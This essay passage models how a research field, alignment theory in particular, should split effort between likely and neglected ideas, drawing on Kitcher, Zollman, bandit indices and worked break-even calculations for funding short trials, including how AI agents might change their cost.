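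Continental drift is one of Kitcher's examples. By the 1920s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks science was better off because they did, even if the evidence at the time was against them. On this view, a researcher can be right to work on an idea they think is probably false when enough people are already working on the likelier one.

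### Dividing a field between two ideas

Suppose 40 researchers can work on idea A or idea B, and at most one of the ideas can succeed. With unlimited staff, A would have a 50% chance of success and B a 10% chance. Each researcher who joins an idea closes about a tenth of the gap between its present chance and its maximum. (The numbers are hypothetical, but Kitcher uses the same kind of curve.)

The first researcher on A adds 4.8 percentage points to the field's chance of success, and the first on B adds 0.95. Each new researcher on A adds less than the one before, and the 18th would add 0.87 points, so that person should work on B instead. Once 28 people work on A and 12 on B, one more would add 0.29 points on either. This split gives the field a 53.9% chance of success, compared with 49.1% if all 40 worked on A.

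Kitcher's formula implies that a field divides its effort best when the next researcher would add the same amount to either idea. In this example, B is a fifth as promising as A, yet it deserves 30% of the researchers. In a field of 17 researchers it would deserve none, and in a field of 100 it would deserve 42.

Kitcher also considers ideas that need a critical mass of researchers. Suppose an idea needs ten people to reach its full potential. On his second curve, one person achieves 2.8% of that potential and five achieve half of it, with the fifth and sixth each adding 14.8%. A lone researcher would achieve almost nothing, even if a team of ten would be well worth funding. A funder should therefore ask whether a whole team would be worthwhile, because asking about one more researcher gives the wrong answer. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a group of people at once.

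Sceptics expect ambitious researchers to take up neglected ideas, since anyone who makes one work gets the credit. Kitcher found that this can happen. In his model, scientists want only to win a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 40 researchers work on A, each has a 1.2% chance of the prize. Anyone who switched to B alone would have a 0.95% chance, so nobody switches and B gets no one instead of 12. But if each idea's chance of success rose ten times as fast as people were added, prize-seekers would settle at 34 on A and 6 on B, which is almost as good as the best division. In this model, competition for credit works well when a few people can make quick progress, which is rarely true of alignment theories.

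### When researchers share results

Kitcher's ruler knows each idea's chances in advance, but real researchers have to learn them by working on the idea, and they may give up too early. Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better than the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a mildly unfavourable result, one that is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse.

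After the four researchers share their results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody tries the treatment again, so they never find out that it was better. Two such results would occur together 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have stayed at 56% and she would have run another experiment.

Something like this happened with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and persuaded most researchers to stop looking for a bacterial cause. He had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified it about thirty years later and won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Medicine for the discovery.

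Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers choosing between two treatments. Groups in which each researcher saw only two neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that restricted sharing helps only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 tests per round, the benefit fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when groups were larger or collected more data at once. With 100 researchers, groups that shared everything found the better treatment 99.1% of the time, in about 20 rounds. Groups whose members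 each shared with only two neighbours always found it, but took about 1,977 rounds.

Alignment theory has few researchers and little data, and it's hard to tell good theories from bad ones, so Zollman's result may hold there. Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone knows which real communities resemble the model. They also think there are better remedies than hiding results, such as researchers continuing to test both options, or agreeing on how much evidence should settle the matter. These remedies suit an idea with one advocate better than hiding results does, because hardly anyone is reading about it already.

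Sharing arguments but keeping verdicts private can also leave some scientists favouring the wrong theory. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a community choosing between the old phlogiston theory of burning and the oxygen theory. Half of the simulated scientists observed gases and the other half changes in weight. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen. Models of this kind often give conflicting results about whether communication helps. In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad argues that this is because modellers mean different things by communication.

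There is more agreement that variety helps. Zollman (2025) reports in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, that in both simulations and experiments with people, groups do better on hard problems when their members try different things. In the simulations in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009), mavericks also made the researchers who follow others more productive. But exploring is a public good, because the explorer does the work and everyone benefits. Researchers left to themselves will probably do too little of it, which gives funders a reason to pay for more.

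### The bonus for an option that few have tried

How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how little people know and how much time they have left. Statisticians study this with bandit problems, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A gambler has several machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The gambler wins less by spending time on a poor machine or by ignoring a good one.

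One solution is to give each machine a score, called an index, and always play the machine with the highest index. An uncertain machine's index is the payout rate that a machine with a known rate would need to be equally attractive. The table gives the index for three machines, each with an estimated payout rate of 50%, when the gambler initially thinks every rate is equally likely.

| Record so far | One play left | Two plays left | Three plays left |
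|---|---|---|---|
| Never played | 50.0% | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| 2 wins, 2 losses | 50.0% | 52.4% | 54.0% |
| 50 wins, 50 losses | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.3% |

With two plays left, the gambler who starts with the untried machine has an estimated 50% chance of winning the first play. After a win, the estimate rises to two-thirds, so the gambler plays the machine again. After a loss, it falls to one-third, and the gambler switches to the known machine. If the known machine pays out 55.6% of the time, this plan gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.556, or 1.11 expected wins, the same as playing the known machine twice.

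The index exceeds 50% because the gambler can abandon a bad machine but keep playing a good one. The excess shrinks as the machine's record grows, because another play then reveals less. It also shrinks as fewer plays remain, and it is zero on the last play, when the gambler can no longer use the information. The mathematician John Gittins proved in the 1970s that when later payoffs are discounted at a constant rate, always playing the machine with the highest index of this kind is the best possible policy.

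A researcher who expects dangerous AI within two years should therefore explore less than one who expects it in twenty. The bonus is for uncertainty about an idea, so if ten competent people have studied a theory and explained why it fails, it deserves little or no bonus, even if nobody works on it.

### A staged trial

A funder can pay for a short trial of an idea and continue only if it goes well. Suppose the trial takes 0.5 researcher-years, the follow-up work takes 10, and a good idea produces as much value as 50 researcher-years spent elsewhere in the field. A good idea passes the trial 70% of the time, and a bad one passes 10% of the time. All of these figures are assumptions.

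If p is the probability that the idea is good, the expected net value of the trial is

0.7p × (50 − 10) − 0.1(1 − p) × 10 − 0.5 = 29p − 1.5.

The first term is the gain from good ideas that pass, the second is the follow-up work wasted on bad ideas that pass, and the last is the effort spent on the trial. The trial breaks even when p is about 5.2%.

In the earlier example of fifty qualified researchers, an idea that nobody took up had a 7.8% chance of being good if about one of them had examined it, and a 2.7% chance if about five had. A trial gains about 0.8 researcher-years on average at 7.8%, so the funder should pay for it, but loses about 0.7 at 2.7%. If no trial were possible, the full ten years of work would be worthwhile only if the idea had at least a 20% chance of being good. Above about 40%, the funder should skip the trial and start the full work.

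The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for one change at a time.

| Change | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 5.2% |
| The trial costs 1 researcher-year | 6.9% |
| A good idea is worth 200 researcher-years | 1.1% |
| A good idea is worth 20 researcher-years | 18.8% |
| A bad idea passes 2% of the time | 2.5% |
| A bad idea passes 30% of the time | 11.3% |

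How much effort an idea deserves depends most on how valuable it would be if it proved sound, which is also what alignment researchers disagree about most. That value depends on what the same people would achieve elsewhere. Wentworth thinks most mainstream work avoids the real problems, so he might easily value a sound theory of abstraction at 200 years of that work. A critic who thinks the mainstream is making good progress might say 20. They could therefore disagree about whether to try the theory even if they agreed on its chance of success.

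The trial's accuracy also matters a lot. An idea that starts with a 2.7% chance of being good and passes the trial still has only a 16% chance, which is too low to justify ten researcher-years. Failing divides the odds by three, so an idea at 7.8% falls to 2.7%, and a second trial of the same kind would not be worth running.

A half-year trial of each of ten small agendas, with one researcher per agenda, would take five researcher-years, less than 1% of a year's work for a field of 600 researchers.

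### What AI agents change

AI agents could shorten trials by rewriting a theory in standard notation, checking its proofs or programming a first experiment. If they cut the work in a trial from 0.5 to 0.1 researcher-years, the break-even probability would fall from 5.2% to 3.8%. The gain is modest because some bad ideas would still pass the trial. Even if a trial took no researcher time, the break-even probability would be about 3.4%, so acting on the result would still not be worthwhile for an idea with a probability of 2.7%.

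Cheaper trials help more if a funder can run several. Suppose an idea has to pass two trials, each costing 0.1, before the follow-up work starts. If the trials' errors are independent, a bad idea passes both only 1% of the time and the break-even probability falls to 1.1%, so the idea at 2.7% deserves a trial. It would not if the two trials cost 0.5 each, because the break-even probability would then be about 3.4%.

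The mistakes may not be independent. Two copies of one model reading the same text will probably misunderstand the same definition, and a second trial that always agrees with the first adds no information. Agents may also make more mistakes than people. If they pass bad ideas 20% of the time instead of 10%, a single trial with an effort of 0.1 breaks even at 7%, which is worse than the human trial that takes more effort.

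Relying on the same AI system could also narrow the range of ideas that researchers try. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates research teams that make a series of linked decisions, such as which prediction method to use and how to run a clinical trial. Each team could copy a successful neighbour, experiment with decisions in its own speciality, or ask an AI system about the computational ones. When the system gave every team the same advice, it helped only if the teams used it moderately and the computational decisions were fairly separate from the rest. Otherwise the teams settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run.

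Offering a random choice from several good recommendations helped only with the same kind of problem, while advice suited to each team's situation helped much more widely. The simulation used simple rules, so it can't show how often real AI advice would do harm. Still, if fifty researchers ask the same model which neglected theory to read, they are all relying on one opinion, as in a cascade.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, a 2026 paper, cites more direct evidence about how language models explore. In one study, models did not explore reliably in bandit problems unless the prompt helped them, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning. In another, models with built-in reasoning explored much as people do when the payoffs stayed the same, but did worse than people when the payoffs changed. According to the paper, such results differ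 considerably between generations of models, so the newest ones may explore better. A funder can also avoid the problem by choosing the theories and using the agents only to do the work.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude from their simulation that an AI system for science should be able to hold several theories at once and report how strongly it favours each. That would be useful in a trial, because a report that confidence in an idea has fallen from 8% to 5% is more informative than a recommendation to drop it.

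### What a fair trial contains

A trial is informative only if a good idea would have had a real chance of passing. So if an idea is written in its advocate's own notation, someone else should first restate its main claims in standard terms. The advocate should then confirm that the restatement is correct, as Wentworth did when Chan, Lang and Jenner reconstructed his theory. The restatement should keep the mathematics, since a reader can't test an analogy. This is also a good time to check whether the idea already exists under another name, which might make the trial unnecessary.

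The funder, not the advocate, should choose the reader and pay the same whatever the reader concludes. Matolcsi spent three months on infra-Bayesianism, half of the trial assumed here, with Kosoy as his mentor. He criticised her theory anyway, but another student might hesitate to criticise a mentor who could offer a job. Someone whose colleagues dismissed the theory years ago would be just as poor a choice. If the funder can afford two readers, they should write their reports before they talk to each other.

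Before the trial starts, everyone should also agree on what the reader will attempt, what result would count as a pass, and when the trial ends. For natural abstractions, the reader might use the theory to predict which concepts two networks will share, and the idea would pass if the predictions beat a simple alternative. Agreeing in advance stops the advocate from asking for another six months whenever the result is bad. It also keeps the funder from giving up after one discouraging month, as Zollman's medical researchers did after one round of experiments.

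The most serious objection is that trials favour ideas that are easy to test. Half a year may be too short for a good theory to show any result. If a good theory passes only 20% of the time, the break-even probability rises to 16.7%. Failure is then almost no evidence against the theory, lowering a 7.8% probability that it is good only to about 7%. A longer trial might solve this, but if it took two researcher-years to get back to a 70% pass rate, the break-even probability would be 10.3%. Wentworth could fairly say that funders who use this method will again favour whatever is easiest to study. But slow theories do take more research time to explore, and a funder who expects a large enough payoff can still justify that time. It would be a mistake to give a slow theory a short trial and treat its failure as a refutation.

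Skilled readers are also scarce. The 2025 count of the field found only eight full-time equivalents in agent foundations, so ten half-year trials would take more than half their working time for a year. If a reader's time is worth three times the average, a trial uses the equivalent of 1.5 researcher-years instead of 0.5. It then breaks even at 8.6%, so the idea at 7.8% no longer deserves one. A funder could pay newcomers instead. They would be more likely to misjudge a theory, but even a failed trial would leave the field with one more person who could read the next theory.
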